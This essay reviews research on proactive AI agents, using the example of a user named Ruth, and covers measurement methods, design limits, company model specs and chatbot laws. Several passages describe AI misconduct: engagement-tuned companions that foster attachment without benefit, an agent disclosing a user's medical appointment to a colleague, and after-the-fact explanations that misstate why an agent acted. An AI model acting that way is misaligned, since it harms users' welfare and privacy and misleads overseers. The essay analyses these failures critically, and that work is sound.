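In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model to behave more or less like someone seeking a friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

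Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with the friendlier versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in the future, by about 6 points on each measure. Yet they found the AI no more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better after the month.

About 45 per cent of participants came to like the AI more and to miss it more, as the builders would expect of a good product. But 23 per cent missed it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues expect one more person to miss the AI more while liking it less for every 23 who get a friendlier version instead of a distant one. The finding matters for any agent that cultivates a relationship with its user, as Meta instructs Muse to do. It also suggests that companies misjudge warmth when they train on people's reactions to single conversations, because warmth is most appealing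 in those conversations.

A trial by OpenAI and MIT provided less evidence about cause and effect. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the trial, which compared voice with text chatbots and personal with impersonal tasks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that people who chatted for longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. However, every group used a chatbot, and lonely people may simply chat more.

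In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Some in the two-week group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group was still less lonely.

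These people chose to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so a company would have counted them as satisfied customers. The time they usually spent with AI didn't predict how much the break reduced their loneliness, so a measure of daily use would have missed the effect. But people who had held their accounts for longer benefited more from the break.

The harm was small and confined to people's social lives. Their mood, broader wellbeing and working hours didn't change significantly during the two weeks, though they may have got less done in those hours. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who valued it most. Before the final survey, 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group.

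For longer periods, the evidence is only observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Some users may have turned to a chatbot because they were already losing touch with their friends.

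An agent like Ruth's could increase such losses by answering colleagues for her, since she might have enjoyed those small exchanges, or reduce them by reminding her to write back to her sister.

### When use and benefit rise together

Use and benefit often rise together, and the builders have good examples. Cunningham and colleagues report that after YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, people were watching 0.5 per cent less at three weeks but more than a comparison group at three months. Facebook ran roughly the opposite experiment, removing some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after one month but lower after two years.

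Companion chatbots can also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which talking to one relieved loneliness because people felt heard.

In these cases, unlike the farewell tricks, the company improved what people got instead of making it harder to stop, and people had time to decide for themselves whether to come back. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a return visit is better evidence of benefit when the considered self made the decision. If Ruth opens her agent every Monday morning to see what is due that week, the builders can fairly count that as evidence that it helps her, but her tap on a buzzing phone at 10:41 is much weaker evidence.

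Even in good cases like YouTube's, it remains partly unclear whether users are better off, because companies can rarely detect changes in welfare. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to a feed typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general wellbeing. Small effects on most people could hide larger effects on a few, as Allcott and colleagues' wide range of results suggests.

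Engagement is also harder to interpret for an agent than for a video site, because a good agent finishes jobs so that its user doesn't have to think about them. If Ruth's visits fell from 40 a week to 10, she might have given up on the agent, or it might have become so reliable at catching refunds and clashes that she no longer needed to check. To find out, the company would have to look at what had happened to the refunds and clashes, and ask Ruth.

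## How developers could measure whether unrequested initiatives help

Checking what became of Ruth's refunds, and asking her about them, takes more work than counting her taps. A small calculation shows why a developer should bother. Suppose, as before, that a wanted initiative gains Ruth 0.6 and an unwanted one costs her 0.3, and assume for now that she wanted every initiative she accepted. Three agents might then have these effects in a day:

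| Agent | Initiatives | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Net effect on Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 10 | 3 | 30% | −0.3 |
| Selective | 3 | 2 | 67% | +0.9 |
| Timid | 1 | 1 | 100% | +0.6 |

A company that counted accepted initiatives would choose the busy agent, even though it is the only one that leaves Ruth worse off than having no agent. Acceptance rates aren't a safe replacement, because the company would then choose the timid agent, which helps Ruth less than the selective one.

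Ruth may also accept things she didn't want. If she later regrets one of the two initiatives she accepted from the selective agent, the agent's score falls from 0.9 to zero, while its acceptance rate stays at 67 per cent.

### What to record

To learn whether initiatives help, a developer has to start recording before the agent sends any message. Tang and colleagues recommend defining the agent's decision points in advance, such as every new email or every fifteen minutes. At each one, the agent should log what it could see, what it had permission to do, what it chose and how confident it was, even when it stays silent.

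*Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (Seewald, Smith and colleagues, 2018) gives similar advice to researchers who test health apps. It also suggests storing "no response" instead of a blank when someone ignores a message. Otherwise, analysts can't tell whether the person lost interest or the phone never received the message.

If an agent makes some of its choices at random, its developer should log the probability of each choice. Suppose the agent contacts its user at a random 20 of the 100 moments when it is unsure. To estimate what would happen if it always stayed silent when unsure, the developer can count each of the 80 silent moments 1.25 times, so that they represent all 100. If the agent had made contact at all 100, there would be no silent moments to base the estimate on. Tang and colleagues warn that this simple weighting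 assumes the moments don't affect each other, but one message often changes how the next is received, so a long series of messages needs a more complicated version.

The developer should then count false alarms, preferably per hour, because an hourly count is easier to picture than an error rate. Accuracy is a poor measure when people rarely want help. If Ruth wants it at 50 moments in 1,000, an agent that never speaks is right 95 per cent of the time. The gate from the earlier example caught 90 per cent of those moments, but its 10 per cent error rate on the rest produced 95 false alarms in her 40-hour week, or more than two an hour.

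Missed opportunities are much harder to find. The same gate stayed silent at 860 moments, and Ruth would have wanted help at five of them. If the developer asked her about silent moments chosen at random, it would take about 170 questions to find one missed opportunity. No user would answer that many, but the developer could ask 1,000 users about five moments each and expect to find about 29 missed opportunities. The agent would have to show users what it had held back, since few could say whether they had wanted help at a particular moment without knowing what the help was.

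People should also be able to answer that they wouldn't have minded either way. In the self-paced recordings that Zhao and colleagues studied, annotators judged a remark from the instructor optional after 17.5 per cent of completed steps. If people could answer only yes or no, developers would count many such moments as errors even though nobody minded.

The agent should later ask some of the users it messages whether they were glad of the contact. This delayed endorsement can reveal regrets that a tap doesn't show. Ruth may send the draft that mentions her medical appointment because she is busy, then wish by the evening that she hadn't. Health researchers used a similar method in HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. The app collected ratings of its usefulness and burden every evening, according to *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015).

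The questions should cover some of the messages people dismissed, because a reminder can help someone even if they swipe it away a second after seeing it. For a refund, it makes sense to ask again after the money should have arrived.

Ruth can't report everything, though. Office workers were largely unaware of how long alerts kept them from their work, so the developer should also time how long Ruth takes to return to hers. An agent that can see her documents could record when she stops typing and when she starts again. But people often stop typing without any prompt, so the developer would have to compare these gaps with gaps at similar moments when the agent stayed silent. This means watching people more closely, which is a reason to limit it to a small group of volunteers.

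Finally, the developer should count the actions that users undo and the complaints from other people. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, recommends tracing each failure to its source, such as observation, inference or authorisation. For example, if the agent tells Ruth's colleague about her appointment, the failure is in authorisation.

Counting undone actions misses some of the harm because nobody can undo an email that someone has read, and Ruth's colleague has no button to undo what Ruth's agent did. A developer could put a complaint link in every message an agent sends to a third party, and should weigh complaints by severity, since one person losing a place on a waitlist matters more than dozens of people swiping away a restaurant suggestion.

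### Leaving some people alone

A developer can't tell from even a perfect log how Ruth's week would have gone if the agent had left her alone. To estimate that, the developer has to make the agent leave some people alone and compare their outcomes with those of other users.

The simplest way is to use a holdout group. The developer randomly selects some new users and gives them an agent that can do everything other users' agents can, but acts only when asked. After several months, the developer compares the two groups' refunds, missed deadlines, stress and hours of undisturbed work. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between big groups is good evidence of the initiatives' effect.

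This measures the total effect, including harms that no single message causes, such as the strain of expecting the next one. It would also measure a benefit the builders expect, that people who learn what an agent can do will ask it for more.

But the total doesn't show which messages to keep. If the two groups do equally well, the initiatives may have had no effect, or price alerts may have helped people about as much as restaurant suggestions annoyed them. In the second case, the developer should keep the alerts and drop the suggestions.

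A micro-randomised trial can separate them. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Each time the app could contact a person, it randomly chooses whether to do so. One person may be randomised hundreds of times, rather than assigned to a group once. Researchers then compare what happened after the moments with contact and after those without.

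### HeartSteps, five times a day

The first HeartSteps trial lasted 42 days, and 37 adults completed it. Each participant chose five times a day when the app could send a suggestion. At each of these times, the app had a 30 per cent chance of suggesting a short walk, a 30 per cent chance of suggesting a minute or two of movement, and a 40 per cent chance of sending nothing. This works out to an average of about three suggestions a day.

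The team originally planned two suggestions a day. In pilot testing, people didn't see about one a day because their phones were in a bag or a coat pocket, so the team raised the number.

The app never sent a suggestion when someone seemed to be driving or had just been walking, and participants could turn the suggestions off for a few hours. At all other times, the app chose at random whether to send one. The researchers counted steps over the next 30 minutes because they thought 5 or 15 minutes would give people too little time to act, while an hour would include too much unrelated walking.

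Each person had 210 of these decision points over 42 days, for a total of 7,770 across the group. The trial could be so small because it had so many decision points. Seewald and colleagues calculate that 32 people were enough for a good chance of detecting a fairly small effect, because the analysis compares each person with themselves as well as with others.

People took an average of 253 steps in the half hour without a suggestion, and a suggestion added 35. That difference could just barely be due to chance. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to move briefly had no detectable effect. A developer could reasonably have kept the walking suggestions and dropped the others, but a holdout group alone wouldn't have shown the difference between them.

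The effect also faded. At the start of the trial, a suggestion to walk added 271 steps, but by day 29 Seewald and colleagues could no longer detect any effect. A company that stopped testing after a week would have seen only the early gain, and by the fifth week it would have been interrupting people three times a day with little or no benefit.

Even with a lasting rise in steps, people might not have been more active overall. Qian and colleagues point out that someone who walks after a suggestion may walk less at other times. Researchers can't detect this from the half-hour count, but they could with a holdout group, by comparing everyone's steps over the whole trial.

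A similar trial of Ruth's agent could show whether she welcomes messages more while sorting her inbox than while writing. The agent would always send warnings about a missed flight, because developers shouldn't withhold them for an experiment. The trial therefore couldn't measure how useful these warnings are, but that limitation seems acceptable.

The trial estimates something quite specific:

effect of contact = average outcome if the agent makes contact now − average outcome if it doesn't

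The average covers only moments when contact was possible, and it depends on how often the agent has already been in touch. Qian and colleagues compare an app that sends something every other day with one that sends four messages a day. Users of the second app may have stopped paying attention by the time the next message arrives, so that message could have close to zero effect even if it is just as good. A developer therefore can't use a trial of three messages a day to determine what would happen with ten.

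A trial can randomise whole schedules as well as single messages. BariFit, a 120-day trial for people who had had weight-loss surgery, did both. Each morning it randomised whether each person got a reminder to record their food. It also randomised people once, either to get a step goal every day or to have about one day a week without one. An agent's developer could copy this by giving a random half of users one day a week without unrequested messages, while randomising individual messages for everyone.

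### Steps are easier to count than help

HeartSteps had one aim and an obvious way to measure progress towards it. Ruth's agent might claim a refund and later suggest a restaurant, and no single count can show whether both actions helped her.

An thinks this problem holds back the whole field. The survey *When Should the Agent Speak?* argues that agents can now complete long tasks, but nobody has properly modelled the decision to act unprompted. Mobile health apps can learn good timing because they randomise contact and check it against a validated near-term outcome. Open-ended assistance has no such outcome, so developers have no agreed reward for training an agent and can't easily tell whether one agent's timing is better than another's.

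An proposes a benchmark that explicitly penalizes agents for interrupting. In a machine-scored test on 131.5 hours of seeded labels, its measures distinguished between a set of reference policies. That is a sensible first check, since a score that couldn't distinguish between them would be useless. The test doesn't establish that people would be better off with the highest-scoring policy, and somebody still has to decide how large the penalty for an interruption should be.

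Even in mobile health, researchers can change their minds about the right outcome. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version of HeartSteps learned to maximise steps over the next 30 minutes. The third will measure how people feel about physical activity, because recent evidence suggests that this matters more for whether they keep it up. The team made this change after spending years improving the timing of messages. Their experience supports An's view that choosing an outcome is hard, but it also suggests that developers can start with an imperfect one and correct it.

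Developers can avoid part of the problem by measuring more than one outcome. Qian and colleagues note that a single trial can judge each part of an app by a different measure. Developers could judge an agent's refund alerts by the money people received, its reminders by the promises they kept, and its calendar warnings by the clashes they avoided. They would use the same measures of harm for all three, such as stress and time away from work.

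For a restaurant suggestion or an idea for a new business, the best measure may be whether the user was later glad of it. An's objection therefore applies most strongly to open-ended suggestions, where the builders' case is also weakest.

Someone who wants an overall score still has to decide how many minutes of lost concentration a refund is worth. Tang and colleagues propose that developers either set such weights before the trial or report each result separately. Separate results are probably better for the public, since Ruth may value an undisturbed morning more than the company does.

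### People who stop answering, and people who leave

Asking users whether they welcomed an interruption interrupts them again. If the selective agent followed each of its three daily messages with a question, it would contact Ruth six times a day and might become as tiresome as the busy agent.

Health researchers find it hard to keep people answering surveys. SARA, one of the trials that Qian and colleagues describe, tested ways to get young people to complete a daily survey about their feelings and experiences. The researchers tried song lyrics and celebrity quotes before the survey, and memes as a reward afterwards.

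A developer with many users can mostly avoid this problem by asking each of them very little. If 1,000 people answer one question a week, the developer gets more than 4,000 answers a month. The app can show the question when the user next opens it instead of sending a notification. But people who open the app and answer questions probably like the agent more than those who don't, so the developer should also pay a small random sample of users to answer and check whether their replies differ from the volunteers'.

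People who switch the agent off are a bigger problem. Suppose an agent makes 60 of its 100 users better off by an average of 0.9 a day and the other 40 worse off by an average of 1.2. If those 40 switch it off and the company surveys only the remaining users, it will report an average gain of 0.9. The average gain across all 100 users was only 0.06.

Researchers with nothing to sell also leave disengaged people out of their analyses. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later analysis of the HeartSteps data, dropped everyone who had never interacted with the app, which left 27 of the 37 participants. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used ten people from a later HeartSteps trial, chosen partly because less than 40 per cent of their data was missing. Both papers present statistical methods that need plenty of data, so the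 exclusions were reasonable there, but they would be a bad choice for a company that wants to know whether its agent annoys people. Gazi and colleagues advise keeping disengaged participants in the data as far as possible, because real users disengage too.

Micro-randomised trials have a less obvious version of this problem. When a HeartSteps participant turned the suggestions off, the app stopped randomising, so those hours didn't count towards the estimated effect. If an agent irritates Ruth so much that she silences it every morning, the trial will measure its effect only in the afternoons, when she minds it less, and could make the agent look better than it is.

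A holdout comparison can correct for this if the developer counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who left on the second day. The developer would need a way to reach those people, perhaps by asking everyone at the start to agree to one short survey six months later.

### Waiting a year for an answer

Some effects take months to appear, as Facebook found when it sent people fewer notifications. Loneliness, dependence and a weaker sense of control may also build up slowly.

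Researchers can run long trials. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes the plan for a HeartSteps trial that randomised suggestions for a year. But when Tang and colleagues compared 13 representative benchmarks and studies of proactive agents, they found none that had followed individuals over a long period. The closest, a classroom deployment, covered 1,508 students for a semester, but by design it kept no record of which student asked which question, so it couldn't show how any of them changed.

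During a year-long holdout, the company will probably replace the model several times, so the result will describe a mixture of agents, some of which no longer exist. People in the holdout group may also install a rival's proactive agent, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. The trial is still worth running despite these problems. A company can keep a small holdout group permanently, add new people to it every month, and use short micro-randomised trials to test individual changes in the meantime.

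### What an outside auditor would need

A company that runs all these tests itself can still get the answer it wants. It could measure eight outcomes and publish only the best one, or end the trial when the results look most favourable. Even honest staff might do this, because it's easy to believe that a disappointing measure was the wrong one.

An outside auditor should therefore see the plan before the trial starts, including the main outcome, the length of the trial and the weight given to each harm. Afterwards, the auditor would need the full record of decisions, including the moments when the agent did not act and the probabilities, and a list of everyone ever assigned to a group. A summary of active users would leave out people who stopped using the agent, and the auditor most needs to find them.

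The auditor would also need to know which version of the model was running and what instructions and permissions it had. Tang and colleagues want agents to record, at the time they act, what triggered the action and which permissions they checked. An explanation the model writes later may sound convincing but have little to do with why it acted.

This would be a lot of data about people's private lives, but the auditor doesn't need to read Ruth's email. The HeartSteps team stored participants' locations for the long term only as "home", "work" or "other". An agent could similarly record a low-urgency calendar clash without mentioning a doctor. The auditor could then ask a few volunteers for permission to check these labels against the original messages.

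A company's records about itself may still be incomplete. To check them, an auditor could open some ordinary accounts without telling the company, note every message that arrives, and see whether the log contains them all. The auditor should also choose whom to survey, including former users and people who received an agent's emails without ever installing one. The company has little reason to look for Ruth's colleague, who may have the clearest view of what the agent disclosed.

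## How developers and lawmakers can limit unrequested initiatives

An auditor who surveys Ruth's colleague can learn that Ruth's agent disclosed her medical appointment, but only after the disclosure. To prevent such harms, a developer has to limit what the agent may start on its own, and when and how often it may contact Ruth.

### Permissions set in advance

A developer can keep each kind of initiative off until the user turns it on. Each kind needs its own switch because the case for alerts is much stronger than the case for suggestions. A user might accept price alerts and calendar warnings but refuse restaurant suggestions and emails sent in her name, and a single switch would make her take all of them or none.

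Companies already let users control which data an agent can access. When OpenAI launched Pulse, Axios reported that its connections to other apps were off by default and that users could switch them on or off at any time. But permission to read a calendar doesn't limit what the agent then does with it. If unrequested help is also opt-in, people may leave off useful kinds they have never seen, so developers should show them an example of each kind during setup.

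An allow list narrows a permission by naming the people, sites or accounts an agent may deal with. It works best when the software blocks everything else. Team Agent had such a list for private messages, though one user couldn't remember anyone agreeing to them. A list of recipients also doesn't limit what the agent says. If Ruth's colleague is on the list, the agent can still tell the colleague about Ruth's appointment, so Ruth also needs rules about which subjects the agent may mention.

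Developers can also widen an agent's freedom step by step, as some of Team Agent's users wanted, but it is hard to know how long a good record has to be. An agent that gets one draft in ten wrong would still get twenty in a row right about 12 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). Ruth's twenty approved drafts are therefore weak evidence that her agent has reached the 90 per cent accuracy it needs before it sends emails in her name. She would have to see 29 good drafts in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If she could tolerate only one mistake in a hundred emails, she would need 299. Few people will check that many, and they would have to start again for each new kind of task, so it is more realistic for the agent to keep asking for approval when a mistake would do serious harm.

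### A daily budget for contact

A contact budget limits how many times a day an agent may contact its user. The agent ranks what it has found and sends only the most valuable items.

Suppose Ruth's agent finds ten messages it could send her today. The chance that she wants a given message is 90 per cent for two of them, 50 per cent for another three, and 20 per cent for the other five. As before, each wanted message is a gain of 0.6 for her and each unwanted one is a loss of 0.3.

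| Rule | Messages sent | Expected effect on Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 10 | +0.87 |
| Send the best three | 3 | +1.17 |
| Send whatever passes her 33 per cent threshold | 5 | +1.47 |

If the agent's estimates are right, the budget does worse than Horvitz's threshold because it drops two messages worth sending. Its advantage is that it limits the damage when the company has a reason to lower the threshold. A company that gains 0.2 from every contact, and otherwise cares about Ruth's welfare as much as its own gain, would send all ten. With a budget of three, it has to choose, and since each message brings it the same 0.2, that gain can't affect which three it picks. (This stops being true if the company earns a commission on some of them. Concert tickets would then move up the list.)

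On a quiet day, a budget can become a quota. If the agent found only the five unlikely items, the same company would still send three of them, leaving Ruth 0.36 worse off. Developers should therefore combine a budget with a threshold.

The agent also can't rank the whole day's messages at 10:41, because most of them haven't come up yet. It has to guess what it would give up later by using a message now. If that is worth m, the threshold becomes

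p* = (C + m) / (B + C)

With m at 0.15, Ruth's threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.50. As the end of the day approaches with messages to spare, m falls towards zero and the threshold returns to 0.33.

The evidence for budgets is indirect. Facebook's experiment with fewer notifications and the fading effect of HeartSteps' suggestions both give reasons to send less, but neither shows how many messages a day a personal agent should send. A budget also limits only the number of messages, so a company could stay within it and still take up more of the user's attention by putting several suggestions in each one.

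### Holding a message until a better moment

Horvitz's 1999 advice to consider waiting does not specify how long to wait. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, by Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, examines a policy called bounded deferral. If the user is busy when a message arrives, the system holds it until they are free or a maximum delay runs out, whichever comes first.

The researchers logged 4,803 busy spells among 113 people at Microsoft over three working days. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within a minute or two. They then used a week of two people's email to work out how many alerts would have reached them while they were busy. Delaying alerts by up to four minutes would have cut the number from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to zero for the other.

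These are impressive reductions for such a short wait, but the researchers calculated them from logs, and neither person worked under the policy. The results also depend on how "busy" was defined. Each user chose rules based on computer activity and nearby conversation, and such a system might classify Ruth as free when she stops typing to think about a sentence. In a smaller part of the study, two people labelled recordings of their own work. The periods when an interruption would have been most disruptive lasted 21 seconds on average for a program manager and 202 seconds for a software developer, so a delay that suits one person may be too short for another.

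Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, treat the length of the wait as a decision problem. In a simplified version, the agent should wait another minute as long as

chance that the user becomes free in that minute × harm avoided > value lost by a minute's delay

Suppose interrupting Ruth in the middle of a paragraph does 0.6 units more harm than interrupting her between tasks, and there is a 5 per cent chance each minute that she will finish. Each minute of waiting then has an expected benefit of 0.03 units. News of a refund loses almost no value in a minute, so the agent should hold it. If her train has been cancelled and the news loses 0.05 units of value each minute, the agent should tell her at once.

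A maximum delay guarantees that a message arrives, but it may arrive at a bad moment. If Ruth writes for two hours and the maximum delay is one hour, the agent will still interrupt her, and the news will be older because of the delay.

With batching, the agent delivers everything at fixed times, as Pulse did with one new set of updates a day. This is easier to build than a system that detects when she is free, and the agent doesn't have to watch her work. Three batches a day reduced stress in the trial of phone notifications, but a fixed schedule holds back urgent news, such as a train cancellation, for as long as it holds back a restaurant suggestion.

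### Raising a hand

An agent can also signal that it has something to say and let people decide whether to hear it. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a speech agent that joins Zoom meetings. The agent reads a document beforehand, then speaks when participants miss or misstate a fact from it and don't correct themselves.

In October's study, 23 people took part in 14 meetings about a research paper. In the first part of each meeting, Jarvis spoke whenever it found an opening. In the next part, it raised its hand in Zoom and waited for permission. On a five-point scale, the average rating for "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 to 4.70, and the rating for not interrupting others rose from 3.83 to 4.57. Participants rated its timing about the same in both parts.

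Everyone tried the two versions in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to Jarvis. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present the ratings as a controlled comparison. When asked which they preferred, 10 people chose the raised hand, 5 chose the agent that simply spoke, and 8 said it depended, which gives hand-raising some support but is well short of a consensus.

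A member of the research team also made the participants' job easy by leading every meeting and giving Jarvis permission to speak, so the others didn't have to watch for its raised hand. Even so, one in ten of Jarvis's waits lasted more than 50 seconds, and nine of its 164 planned contributions expired because nobody called on it within a minute.

Jarvis also gives people a chance to fix a problem before it steps in, and this restraint may be more useful to Ruth. In simulated discussions, it stayed silent 97 per cent of the time after speakers had corrected their own mistakes. Without this restraint, it spoke before the correction in 80 per cent of cases. Ruth's agent could wait to see whether she answers her colleague at lunch, and draft a reply only if she doesn't.

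On a phone, the closest an agent can come to offering help without interrupting is to show a silent badge on its icon. But Pinterest's badges were also silent, and they kept bringing people back to the app for more than a year. Developers who want the badge to be only an offer should make it disappear when the user ignores it.

### Letting users set the timing

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-week study by Google DeepMind and Cornell University that tried out marks of this kind. The 16 participants, all from a large software company, created AI "partners" to help with their writing. They gave each partner a role, such as finding evidence, and chose one or more events that could prompt it, such as a five-second pause, the end of a sentence or a selection of text. They also described in words when its help would be relevant,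 for example when a claim lacked support.

When both conditions were met, a small tag appeared beside the draft and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it. Over the week, participants received 1,100 tags and opened 42 per cent of them. They ignored 64 per cent of the tags that followed a pause but only 35 per cent of those that followed a selection. A pause is ambiguous because the writer may be stuck or may be thinking without difficulty.

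The tags appeared about once for every minute of writing, a rate that would be unbearable for text messages. Yet participants rated the help 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness. In interviews, they said that the tags were small, stayed out of the main text and disappeared on their own. The study suggests that people will put up with frequent initiatives if ignoring them takes almost no effort. How much the user-set timing contributed is unclear, since nobody used partners with fixed timing. The participants were also already using AI tools for writing at least weekly, and each received $140.

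Users can't foresee everything they will want. Participants in one study enabled 35 of their 54 AI writing partners in only one session each, perhaps because their next piece of writing called for different help. One participant also complained that a partner had stayed silent when it would have been useful.

An agent could instead learn the timing from corrections. In *Tap-to-Adapt* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026), 20 people tapped a screen whenever a speech agent replied too early or too late, and the agent used each tap as a training example. The taps became less frequent over 80-minute sessions. But participants also adapted somewhat to the agent, changing how fast they spoke and how long they paused. A company that sees corrections decline therefore shouldn't assume that the agent's learning explains the whole decline.

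### Labels and undo

For external actions, a developer can label what the agent did and let the user reverse it. Zhang and colleagues' participants could ask a partner to write or revise text, then review the change and accept or revert it. They made 244 such requests and accepted 84 per cent of the changes. Reverting worked well because the text was still in their own draft.

Ruth can't unsend an email, so the agent could hold each one for ten minutes in a list that she can check. But if she is writing her grant application, she won't look, and the agent will treat her silence as permission. The delay is a reasonable safeguard for emails about meeting times, but a poor one for emails about her health.

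A label saying that an agent sent the email would let Ruth's colleague treat it with caution and complain to the right company, though it wouldn't restore Ruth's privacy. Labels can help Ruth more if they also tell her what the agent has learned. Microsoft's design guidelines advise developers to show users immediately how their actions will affect what the system does in future. If Ruth cancels a booking the agent made, it should tell her whether it will stop booking that restaurant, stop booking restaurants altogether, or carry on as before. The user who told Team Agent to respond less never got such an explanation.

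### When a limit blocks a useful alert

All these limits will sometimes hold back a message the user needs. Ruth's agent might use up its three messages by noon and then learn that her flight leaves from another airport. Fewer messages also may not make users calmer. When Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked people to turn off email notifications for a week, some opened their email more often than before and others less often.

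The usual way to avoid delaying urgent messages too long is to make exceptions for them. Horvitz and colleagues gave their email system three classes of urgency, each with its own maximum delay. For one of their two participants, a maximum delay of just over a minute would have kept all high-urgency alerts out of busy periods, while low-urgency alerts needed four minutes. They later built a tool that also forecast how many alerts per hour each class would produce, so users could see a setting's effect before choosing it.

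An exception for urgent messages works only if the agent judges urgency by what the user would lose by waiting for the next summary. With most refunds, the user would lose nothing. The agent also has to be very accurate, because so few messages are urgent that even a small error rate can produce more false emergencies than real ones.

A developer could begin with a short list of easily recognised kinds of emergency, such as same-day travel changes and suspected fraud, and let users remove any of them. The list won't cover every emergency, but it covers most of developers' best examples of proactive help and leaves the company little room to treat a concert suggestion as urgent.

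### What the companies have written down

AI companies publish documents about how their models should behave, and some of these cover engagement and initiative. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec don't allow the assistant to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Under these versions, an agent should also work within a scope agreed with the user, including what side effects it may cause and when it should stop to ask.

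Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says Claude should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is. People return to such a person because they benefit, not out of compulsion. The constitution also says that good professional conduct includes staying within what one has been asked and authorised to do.

Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for AI ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. At the time of the report, Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, but it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

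Microsoft's rule about failing a task is the easiest to test. An auditor can give an agent jobs that it can finish only by exceeding its permissions and count how often it stops. The auditor could test OpenAI's rule on upselling by presenting pairs of situations that differ only in whether OpenAI would profit and comparing the agent's advice. Anthropic's standard is closer to what matters for Ruth but harder to check, because the auditor would have to ask users later whether they were glad to have been contacted.

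All three documents govern the model, but another part of the product may decide when to contact someone. If a company tunes a separate scheduler to bring back users who have drifted away, a model that follows its rules could still write a kind and honest message that nobody needed. A commitment that covers the whole product would be more useful. For example, the company could promise never to contact people because their activity has fallen, and an auditor could check the logs for violations.

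### The law in December 2026

Most US law on chatbots comes from the states. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states that had passed such laws by June 2026. These laws typically require notices and crisis measures for all users and add restrictions on manipulative engagement for minors. They vary most in which chatbots they cover.

| Law | What it does about unrequested contact | Does it reach a general assistant? |
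|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Sets no limit | Possibly |
| New York's companion law | Sets no limit | Probably not |
| New York's S. 9051-B, from January 2027 | Bars unprompted questions about a minor's emotions | Yes, for minors |
| Washington's HB 2225, from January 2027 | Restricts prompts to minors to return for emotional support | Possibly |
| EU Digital Services Act | Restricts manipulative interfaces on online platforms | Mostly not |

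SB 243 covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship. Its text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity related to source information, or technical assistance. That exemption may not cover an agent like Muse, which runs errands but also has instructions to strengthen its relationship with the user. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* also warns that the law could affect chatbots not designed for purely social use.

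Even if SB 243 covers Muse, it doesn't limit how often a chatbot may write first. It does require operators to send unrequested reminders to take a break, at least every three hours of continuing use, to users they know to be minors. California went further in September 2026 with a law that makes chatbot developers assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

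New York's companion law covers only AI systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a conversation about personal matters (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*). A developer could therefore escape the law by removing the unprompted questions, which might be a good result. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, which probably describes dots. Its duties apply to users of any age but are modest. Companions must tell users they aren't human, at the start and every three hours (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). As an exception for urgency, they must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025).

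The state's newer act, New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), is much broader. It covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes general assistants. Its exemption for efficiency tools applies only if the tool can't discuss anything else. For minors, the act bars unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. It also bars using health or personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January.

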